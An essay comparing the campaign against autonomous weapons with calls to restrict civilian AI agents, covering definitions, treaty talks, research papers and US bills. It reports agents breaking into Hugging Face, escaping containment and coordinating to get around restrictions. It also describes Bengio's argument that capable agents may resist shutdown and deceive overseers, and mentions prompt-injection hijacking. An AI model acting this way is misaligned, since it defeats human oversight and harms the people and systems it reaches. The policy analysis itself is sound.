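# Lessons from the campaign to ban autonomous weapons for restricting civilian AI agents

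## What the weapons campaign asked for, and what critics of autonomous AI agents ask for

Since 2012, an international campaign has sought to ban or restrict weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of the governments in the talks now favour binding rules, but there is still no treaty. Since 2025, a looser group of researchers, public figures and legislators has asked for restraint in civilian AI agents. These programs use an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks through tools such as browsers, code and payment accounts.

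The weapons campaign has spent fourteen years asking governments to keep machines from making one kind of decision, so its record is an obvious place to look for lessons. Very few authors directly compare it with the case against autonomous AI agents, so most of the comparison has to be inferred from what each group has argued about its own case.

### An autonomous weapon and an AI agent

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that, once a commander switches it on, selects and fires at anything that moves inside a given area. *Warfare* counts the gun as autonomous even though the commander can switch it off, because the definition depends only on who selects the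 target and who engages it. People in the weapons debate call these two tasks the critical functions. Autonomous weapons in this sense already exist. *Warfare* includes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because a human supervisor could hardly react fast enough to make a difference.

There is less agreement on what counts as an AI agent. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that companies use the word for everything from a single question and answer to a multi-step customer support system. They define agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning settings where the same action can have different results. In their example, a researcher asks for help with a conference paper. The agent looks up highly cited papers from that conference, searches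 the internet for material on the topic, and drafts an outline from what it finds, without anyone approving the steps in between.

Mitchell and colleagues then set out five levels of autonomy, which depend on how much of the program's course the model controls:

- At the lowest level the program simply prints what the model produces.
- One step up, the model chooses between two paths that a developer has written.
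- Next, it picks a tool and decides how to use it.
- A "multi-step agent" runs in a loop: as long as the model judges that there is more to do, the program executes the next step. Developers still decide which functions exist.
- At the top the model writes new code and runs it. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term "fully autonomous agent" for this level.

Much of this depends on the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permission to continue without a human. The same model can rank at the bottom of the scale in one product and near the top in another.

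Both definitions mark a point where a human stops making the next decision. The weapons definition specifies which decisions matter, and there are only two. The definition of a fully autonomous agent instead specifies a technical ability, writing and running code beyond predefined constraints, whatever the code is for, so it could cover both a program that tidies a spreadsheet and one that breaks into a bank.

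### How the weapons campaign changed its demand

In October 2012 Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for activists. The following month Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that argued for a ban, and in April 2013 the coalition launched in public. Its goal was a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The handbook also states this goal in "positive" terms, as retaining meaningful human control over weapons and the use of force. Meaningful human control means that a human has real, informed influence over each use of force. The handbook treats the ban and the control requirement as the same demand, though the two later diverged.

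States first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, then moved the discussion to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty with 128 parties. States attach separate protocols on particular weapons to the treaty, which has five (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The CCW works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects.

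The CCW process moved slowly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces it from informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 to the creation of a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has continued the work since. The group is open to every party to the convention and to non-governmental organisations. By 2018 it had four options, which it listed again in 2019: a binding instrument, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no new measures.

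Meanwhile, the demand was shifting from a ban to a mixture of bans and rules. When Stop Killer Robots last updated its handbook, in February 2020, it counted 30 states that had called for a ban. Military powers including Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had rejected proposals even to negotiate a treaty. In October 2022, 70 states called for "a combination of prohibitions and regulations" in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states conclude a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons by 2026. That December the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution did not itself ban anything or set a deadline for a treaty.

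Diplomats call this mixture the two-tier approach. In a September 2023 declaration by Caribbean states, the upper tier would prohibit unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, along with weapons designed to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would fall into the lower tier, where they would be legal but regulated. A November 2024 version of the GGE's draft is similar. It would forbid the use of LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and would place duties on states over the whole life of any such weapon.

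In November 2026 the campaign published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. By comparison, 30 states had endorsed a ban on the whole category by 2020, so far more governments will endorse binding rules of some kind than had endorsed a ban. The two figures don't show that softening the demand tripled support, because they count different things and the weapons themselves spread in the six years between them.

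By the end of November 2026, the CCW's 128 parties had agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an international instrument, but had not agreed to negotiate a treaty (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

### Who wants to restrict agents, and how

Critics of AI agents have no single coalition or demand. Their proposals come from research papers, an open declaration and several bills in the US Congress.

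Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published one of the two research papers from February 2025. In the title itself, they call on developers to forgo fully autonomous agents, arguing that risks to people grow as users hand over control. They accept "semi-autonomous" systems, which keep some human control, and ask for wide adoption of autonomy levels, reliable ways for humans to override an agent, and methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits. They name no regulator or penalty, so the paper reads more as an appeal to the people who build agents than as a draft for a law.

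The other paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own in the world. This proposal is the clearest version of the call for non-agentic systems, and it has no real counterpart in the weapons campaign, which never had to offer armies a substitute.

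*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is an open declaration with more than 900 individual signatories, including Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. It targets behaviours and designs, and would bar developers from building AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" would need independent review before anyone develops them. The declaration also calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. One of its principles is headed "Meaningful Human Control", the weapons campaigners' phrase. The text does not mention the talks in Geneva, so the borrowing may be unconscious, but the two efforts overlap through the Future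 of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Hardin (2026) announced the declaration for the institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, and Løvold quotes the institute's Max Tegmark condemning the result of the November weapons conference.

The bills followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face during testing. Mitchell and colleagues had written their warning at Hugging Face the year before. According to Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged incidents of their own. Three of the proposals below respond to these events, and the last one predates them.

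- The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, dates from 23 July 2026. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes its main power: the Department of Homeland Security could order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government deems too dangerous. Representative Lieu's office gives the scope as systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.
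- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, goes furthest. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. Individuals who break the ban could face 20 years in prison. The announcement extends the ban to systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, leaves that ability out of its definition of superintelligence and gives the regulator the job of supervising its removal.
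- The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, deals with agents specifically and bans nothing. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for organisations. Common Dreams adds that these would be voluntary. Axios expected the bill on 3 September, while Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), dates its introduction to 9 September.
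- A draft AI AGENT Act from June 2026 pulls in the other direction. Senator Warner's office (2026) proposes a federal registry of trusted agents and would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms.

Of these proposals, only the one by Mitchell and colleagues would have developers give up a whole class of agents because of its autonomy. The Sanders and Casar bill is far harsher, but its restrictions depend mainly on how capable a system is. A less capable agent that writes and runs its own code could fall outside the bill's permanent ban, even though Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build one. They argue for a categorical ban on fully autonomous agents, the strict counterpart of the campaign's original demand, but so far no bill among these four would impose it.

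### Differences that matter from the start

A weapons treaty binds states, which buy the weapons and command the soldiers who use them. Companies build most AI agents, and almost anyone can use them. The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a few very large firms but not a hobbyist who builds an agent at home by writing a scaffold for a freely available model.

The harms differ too. The weapons campaign objects above all to a machine choosing to kill a person, which many people find repugnant before they hear any argument. Mitchell and colleagues consider fourteen values, from accuracy and privacy to sustainability, and find that more autonomy also brings benefits for several of them. The harms they list include loss of life and an agent emptying its owner's bank account. They mention autonomous weapons only briefly, saying that these raise ethical and safety questions "that extend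 beyond those of purely digital agents". This is one of the few direct comparisons in the literature. It comes from people who want restraint in both fields, so it is a good reason to be careful about applying the moral case against weapons to software unchanged.

The weapons campaign seeks a treaty, which would bind only the states that join it. The bills on AI are domestic, so no foreign government can veto them, but they apply only at home unless other countries pass similar laws. To address this gap, Sanders and Casar would instruct the United States to seek international agreements. They could not simply extend the weapons talks to cover the civilian agents that critics want to limit, because the GGE concluded in its first report, in 2017, that its work should not hamper civilian research into autonomous systems or the use of them.

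### Three views and five questions

People hold three views on autonomous weapons and civilian AI agents, although hardly anyone explicitly defends the same view for both. Some want to forgo fully autonomous systems altogether, as the weapons campaign did at the beginning. Others think a ban is a mistake for weapons, agents or both. A third group would keep such systems legal and require human control over their use.

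The weapons campaign and critics of autonomous AI agents differ on five questions. Can a ban's drafters define precisely what it forbids? Can anyone distinguish the forbidden use from permitted uses of the same technology? Does a human formally in control have any real influence once the system is running? Can public pressure outweigh what armies and companies gain from autonomy? Which institutions, if any, could adopt and enforce a restriction?

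## The case for forgoing fully autonomous agents, and what it shares with the case against autonomous weapons

In February 2025, two groups of researchers argued against building certain AI agents, for different reasons. Mitchell and colleagues worried mostly about agents whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worried more about very capable agents that pursue the wrong goal. Progress in AI might make agents less erratic, but it would also make an agent with the wrong goal more dangerous.

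### Why risk rises as users hand over control

Mitchell and colleagues drew on what companies, researchers and journalists had written about agents, along with industry surveys and case studies of deployed systems, and ran no experiments. They sorted the benefits and harms in these sources into their fourteen values. For each value, they asked what happens as a program moves up their scale of autonomy.

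For nine of the fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, they concluded that risk grows with autonomy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), more autonomy brings both extra benefits and extra risks. For example, an agent that needs less guidance helps its user more, but it is also more likely to replace an employee.

Part of the reason is that errors build on each other. Language models sometimes produce false statements that look correct. In a chat window, the user gets one wrong sentence and can check it. When a model chooses tools, the same error can lead it to the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent every later step may rest on that mistake. The user also sees less of the process. This is worse when a system is usually right, because people are more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

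Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that write and run their own code because such agents can create functions their developers never considered, including ones that get around safeguards. At the four lower levels of autonomy, developers write the functions an agent can use, so they can close off dangerous ones, for instance by blocking contact with third parties. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, although they accept that the balance of risk and benefit still depends on the task and on what the human actually does.

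In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025), Mitchell gave an example that uses ordinary technology. Some people use agents to summarise their email, and others use them to post on social media. An agent that does both could publish private messages, along with plausible invented details. She also described full autonomy as a range. At the safer end, the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where the person deploying it decides which software and data it can reach. Hugging Face uses sandboxes, but Mitchell does not consider them foolproof. Models sometimes call functions that don't exist in a software package, and attackers have begun to create those functions to gain access.

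The security argument is the strongest part of this case because it identifies something developers lose at a specific level of autonomy. The claim that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" is harder to accept, since the paper's own appendix lists complete automation of complex processes as a benefit. Mitchell and colleagues would need to show that a semi-autonomous agent could do nearly as much, or that the risk outweighs the gain. A review of the literature on agents can't settle either point, because it collects expected harms without measuring how often they happen.

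The paper briefly discusses autonomous weapons and lists accountability and moral responsibility as open questions, but its main military example is a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for keeping a human between a warning and an irreversible act. It does little to support drawing the line at agents that write their own code, because the computers that raised the alarm wrote none and would rank low on the paper's scale of autonomy.

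### Why a capable agent could be worse than an erratic one

Bengio and colleagues begin their argument with how developers train agents. A model learns to imitate human text, then learns by trial and error, with rewards for good results. Neither method lets developers state exactly what the system should aim for. The goal may be open to an interpretation that nobody intended, which researchers call goal misspecification. An agent may also learn a goal that produces the expected behaviour in every test but different behaviour in real use, which they call goal misgeneralisation.

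An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains more resources. Bengio and colleagues infer that a capable agent may resist shutdown even though nobody gave it that aim, and may deceive people for as long as they have the power to stop it. They don't claim to know how likely this is, so they rely on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a risk is extremely severe and its probability is unknown. They also cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%.

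In September 2026, Bengio applied this account in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* to that summer's incidents, in which agents escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. He uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand for an agent acting as though it wanted whatever earned rewards during training, and his argument does not require the agent to be conscious. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

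Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative, Scientist AI, in which one part generates theories to explain the available data and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it in their research, and developers could use it to study smarter AI more safely. It could also act as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In proposing this last use, Bengio and colleagues accept that agents will exist. They also list milder measures, such as limiting what an AI knows, what actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan. An agent that only books travel already falls within most of these limits, so it is hardly the kind they want to prevent.

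Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build an alternative of this kind, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the mathematics. Their predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x and the training data. Three features are meant to keep it from becoming an agent or doing harm:

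- The data keep "someone claimed this" separate from "this is true", so the predictor can learn what people say and want without adopting their claims or aims.
- Nothing that happens after a prediction goes out feeds back into training as a reward, so training never favours a prediction because of its effects.
- Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software compares the predicted log-odds of harm from answering with those from staying silent. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, it withholds the answer.

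They then prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such patterns are rare among the possible predictors at the outset, and nothing in training selects for them. It does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. The paper specifies what the data labelling must achieve but does not give a finished method for doing it.

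The guarantee covers only the predictor. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues had already explained how someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, acting on the answer, reporting the result and asking again. In the 2026 version, they put any agency the system needs into ordinary code that people can inspect and the predictor can block. The proposal is now closer to the demand for human control than to forgoing agents, since it allows agents as long as people can see and check the part that pursues goals.

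### The arguments against autonomous weapons

AI researchers made a case against autonomous weapons in July 2015, in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The letter was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the first signatories. The total has since passed 34,000.

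The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", so purely defensive systems would stay legal. They argued that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, spread to terrorists and dictators, and set off an arms race. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) added the moral claim that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. Opponents also argue that these weapons are unpredictable and leave nobody accountable.

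Hardly anyone has tested these six arguments on agents that book travel, move money or write code, so any judgment of how well they apply to such agents is largely inference.

### Unpredictability and accountability

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that nobody can know in advance whom such a weapon will attack, because in the field it meets situations its designers never tested and an enemy who is trying to fool it. This premise holds for agents too. Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that nobody can make well-informed predictions about fully autonomous agents, because developers build them on general-purpose models and have a poor grasp of what was in the training data. Agents also face attackers, who can hijack them by giving them new instructions, for example to send out confidential files.

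The two cases differ in how much harm a mistake can do. A weapon that picks the wrong target may kill people, while an agent that books the wrong flight may lose its user the fare. A payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Code has the widest range of consequences, from those of a script that renames files to those of the break-in at Hugging Face. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to keep agents away from actions that nobody can undo, but a weaker reason to forbid every agent that writes code, since many of them work where a mistake wastes a few minutes.

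Bengio, by contrast, thinks people can predict what a more capable agent will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in its place. If he is right, the most dangerous agents are those whose plans succeed, and a long record of reliability on small tasks would be poor evidence that an agent is safe with larger ones.

The accountability argument against autonomous weapons is that an unlawful killing could leave nobody to convict. Criminal guilt usually depends on what a person knew or intended, but the commander did not choose the target, the programmer could not foresee it, and a court cannot punish a machine.

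Civilian law offers more grounds for liability, because a company can owe damages for carelessness even if nobody meant any harm. In a 1995 interview quoted by Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, already predicted that people would question who is responsible when an agent buys something its owner doesn't want. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, addresses this question by examining the developer's design choices and applying the Hand formula, an American test for negligence. Under this test, a defendant was careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L).

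Suppose a payment agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending $50,000 to the wrong account. The expected loss is $50 per transfer, so a company was negligent if it left out a confirmation step that would have cost less than that. Courts usually have to guess the probability and size of a loss, but they could use an agent's own internal risk estimates as evidence of both.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for writing this kind of responsibility into law. It would make developers and deployers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, forbid companies to use AI to escape liability, and introduce criminal penalties for executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Legislators could do all of this without banning any agent, which makes accountability a much weaker argument for a ban in civilian life than in war. An accountability gap would remain where the harm is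 larger than any company could pay for or where nobody can find out who was running the agent.

### Human dignity

The 2018 pledge's objection to autonomous weapons does not depend on how well a machine performs. If it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, it stays wrong when the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, so better engineering can't answer the objection. But the argument applies only to killing, or something close to it, so it doesn't cover software that picks a flight, which harms no one's dignity.

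Some advocates of restraint have still looked to the weapons literature. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites work on killer robots and human dignity, as well as Erich Riesen's moral case in favour of autonomous weapons. But the dignity argument needs a different basis to apply to civilian agents, and two possible bases come from people writing about civilian AI.

In *An ethicist's take*, a response to the Hugging Face break-in, the philosopher Trumbull (2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on whether AI systems share human goals and too little on the methods they may use. He wants companies and policymakers to decide in advance what an agent may not treat as a tool. If that list includes people, the rule resembles Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. An agent that exploited a customer's loneliness to close a sale would break the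 rule, even though nobody would die. This is a plausible civilian counterpart to the dignity argument, but it restricts methods, so a fully autonomous agent that kept to acceptable ones would be legal.

The other candidate is work. In a statement attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, calls work "an essential element of human dignity". But an objection based on work has little to do with autonomy, because an agent that asks for permission at every step can still put someone out of a job.

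The closest civilian equivalent to choosing a target may be a decision that changes someone's life, such as dismissing an employee or refusing medical treatment. People who object to a machine choosing a target might well object to a machine making these decisions alone. That objection would give them a reason to keep certain decisions for humans, much as the weapons campaign wants to do with the critical functions, but no reason to oppose an agent that moves money between its owner's accounts.

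### Lower thresholds, proliferation and arms races

The signatories of the 2015 letter granted that machines could save the lives of their owner's soldiers, but feared that governments would go to war more readily as a result. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a government loses less political support over an offensive war if fewer of its soldiers die at the start.

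Civilian conflicts have thresholds too, mostly in time and money. The economist Daron Acemoglu sees a risk that agents will push every dispute to the brink. In *Two models for agentic AI*, he compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. An AI trained to win never swerves, so two of them crash. The argument fits agents that bargain, litigate or attack computer systems, but not one that books a hotel. A lower threshold for war is almost always bad, but a lower threshold for action is often why people want an agent, for instance to claim a refund they would otherwise be too busy to pursue.

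The argument about proliferation applies better to AI agents. The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare or costly materials. Someone still has to manufacture them, though, and *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* lists drones that cost less than a dollar each among the conditions for a global catastrophe. Anyone with a freely available model and a scaffold can copy an agent without a factory, although the most capable models still need expensive computers.

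The weapons campaign used the threat of proliferation to argue for a ban before the weapons spread, but that argument is harder to make for civilian agents. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), an earlier prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone made them safe "has not borne out". A ban on ordinary coding agents would therefore have to withdraw products that people already use. Pre-emption makes more sense for the superintelligent agents that concern Bengio and colleagues.

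The signatories thought an arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar race among AI companies. They cite Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion US dollars, and argue that competition favours ever more autonomous systems. Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026) for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* also complained that companies are racing towards more autonomy while safety falls behind. Mitchell said that a company that slows down to act responsibly may lose its users to a competitor.

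The harm a race does depends on what the competitors are building. Companies trying to sell the best travel-booking agent are in ordinary competition, so the race argument can't show that agents are dangerous. It does explain why a company that believes its agents are dangerous might build them anyway, and why an appeal to developers, like the one by Mitchell and colleagues, is unlikely to work unless a law backs it. Such a law is easier to imagine for companies than for armies, because one government can bind all the companies in its territory. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this would be enough while states are also competing, and see global coordination as the only solution. They hope a Scientist AI would make agreement easier, because countries could give up the riskiest agents and still enjoy many of the benefits of AI.

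### Practice for governing stronger AI

Several people who argued for limits on weapons now argue for limits on agents, or borrow from arms control to do so. In September 2026, Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes a declaration by laureates who wanted to prevent fully automated self-improvement by AI systems that nobody can monitor or halt, and who called for a treaty to keep meaningful human control over nuclear launch systems.

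The 2015 letter also appealed to professional conscience. Its signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building weapons and whose support helped bring about treaties against them. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, made a similar appeal to the staff of the leading AI companies, but he asked more of them. An AI researcher who follows his advice has to leave the companies that build the most advanced models, whereas a chemist who refuses to make weapons can still work as a chemist almost anywhere.

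Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes the most direct argument for a connection between the two debates. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, a 2020 essay, he called the governance of autonomous weapons a dry run for governing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. Both involve races, secrecy, rival governments and systems that people may fail to control. In both cases, early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. Aguirre argued that rival states would need practice to learn to coordinate, and weapons seemed to him the easiest place to start because the public and most AI researchers disliked them and few powerful interests were pushing for them.

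His readers were divided. One commenter objected that a weapons ban would be practice for the wrong task, because the aim for general AI should be to develop it safely. The commenter also doubted that the landmine treaty offered many lessons for governing AI, and expected defence companies and national security to become formidable obstacles. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison, and that an agreement between rivals on something less important to their armed forces would prove little. Another commenter complained that the institute assumed good legislation was available, without showing that more legislation would work or do more good than harm. Bogosian had already argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* against campaigning on the issue at all.

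Six years later there is still no treaty, and the commenter who expected resistance from military interests seems to have been more accurate than Aguirre. If weapons were the easiest case, the lack of a treaty is a bad sign for any international agreement on general AI. It is weaker evidence about domestic laws on civilian agents, which don't need the consent of rival powers. In his later study *Control Inversion*, listed on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who build them.

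The dry run also left out cyberweapons, the part of the weapons problem that most resembles today's agents. In his 2020 essay, Aguirre set them aside as an important but separate issue and concentrated on machines with physical weapons. However, a break-in by software prompted the American bills of 2026.

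## The case against a ban, for weapons and for agents

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons usually begin by pointing out that frightened, angry and confused soldiers kill civilians in every war. If a machine would kill fewer, they argue, banning it would lead to more deaths. The argument extends easily to civilian work, where software might avoid mistakes that a tired clerk makes. Both versions depend on the machine being safer, which is harder to establish than it looks.

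### Machines compared with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, gave six reasons why robots might one day obey the laws of war better than people do:

- A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that sees through walls.
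- Designers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud a soldier's judgment.
- It need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the habit of reading new information as proof of what one already believes. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- It could watch the soldiers it serves with and report their crimes. Soldiers often won't: *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

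Arkin had little evidence that anyone could build such a robot. His laboratory had made a prototype and tested it in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". In a later exchange, Arkin (2015) limited the proposal to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars between states and alongside human soldiers. Although he was the campaign's best-known scientific opponent, he supported a moratorium until researchers could tell whether the benefits were real, and said he would accept a ban if they proved unattainable.

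Several of Arkin's six reasons don't require autonomy. A remote-controlled robot has no need to protect itself either, its operator can use the same sensors, and a camera can record a crime without being able to shoot anyone. Arkin also mentions software that advises soldiers as another approach. The remaining reasons are speed and freedom from human emotions and preconceptions. Speed matters most against incoming missiles, where few civilians are usually nearby. Emotions do the most damage in crowded places, where a machine would also have the most trouble telling a fighter from a bystander.

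The philosopher Sparrow accepts more of Arkin's case than some other critics do. In *Robots and respect*, he grants that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have admitted. He still considers the practice unethical, for reasons that, like the dignity argument, don't depend on the consequences.

### Why Anderson and Waxman expected a ban to fail

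In their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban mainly on practical grounds. They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. First, a robot scout spots a possible threat and waits for a soldier to decide whether to shoot. The next version shoots unless the soldier vetoes the attack. A later one asks for permission only if it expects civilian harm above a certain level. Each version differs only modestly from the one before, so governments would struggle to agree on where a ban should start.

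Anderson and Waxman also worried that if a treaty forbids development as well as use, no one will find out whether the weapons would have spared civilians. They want supporters of a ban to take responsibility for the risk of losing that benefit. The campaign could reply that its opponents should take responsibility for the risk of testing the weapons in a war.

The best-known argument against a ban is that it would bind only those who would have behaved well anyway. The states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons would have little interest in joining. Unlawful weapons are also easier to make, because a machine that shoots at whoever is firing is much simpler than one that can also weigh the harm to bystanders. A ban could therefore stop only the careful builders. US diplomats still make a version of this argument. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*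 (2026), they regularly tell the Geneva talks that fixed standards of control would hamper armed forces facing adversaries who have no such limits.

The charge is too broad, because it applies to every law of war, including the ones Anderson and Waxman rely on. An army that would ignore a treaty is unlikely to follow a voluntary code of conduct. Anderson and Waxman expect shared norms to make misconduct more damaging politically, but a treaty could do that too. They concede that the ban on poison gas has worked to a considerable extent. They also concede that many people consider the landmine treaty a success, but call it an exception. The charge is more convincing where cheating is hard to detect and brings a large advantage.

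A regulator enforcing a domestic ban on AI agents could find and fine a large company, whatever its intentions, but would have far more trouble with a criminal abroad who runs a downloaded model. If the ban covered agents that find and repair security flaws, it would deprive the people he attacks of a defense without stopping him. This is a good reason to exempt defensive work, but a weaker reason to let large companies build whatever they like, particularly if the most capable agents need computers that only those companies can afford.

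Anderson and Waxman also reject the argument that safer weapons make wars more likely. They argue that withholding a weapon that spares civilians, in order to make politicians hesitate to fight, holds those civilians hostage. This is a serious moral objection, but it doesn't settle whether the weapon would reduce total civilian deaths. If a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each attack but its owner attacks three times as often, total civilian deaths rise by half.

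### Whether existing law is enough

Anderson and Waxman wanted governments to apply existing law to each new weapon and gradually develop shared standards, rather than adopt a treaty. Under international humanitarian law, the law of war, a weapon must meet two main conditions. Soldiers must be able to aim it at a specific target, and it must not cause needless suffering. A machine that selects its own targets can meet both. The law also governs each use of a weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and they must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain.

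Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must check new weapons against these rules. A government lawyer might approve an autonomous weapon for attacks on submarines but reject it for fighting in a city. Anderson and Waxman thought early weapons could avoid the hardest judgments by following a crude rule, such as never firing without permission if a person is within a set distance of the target.

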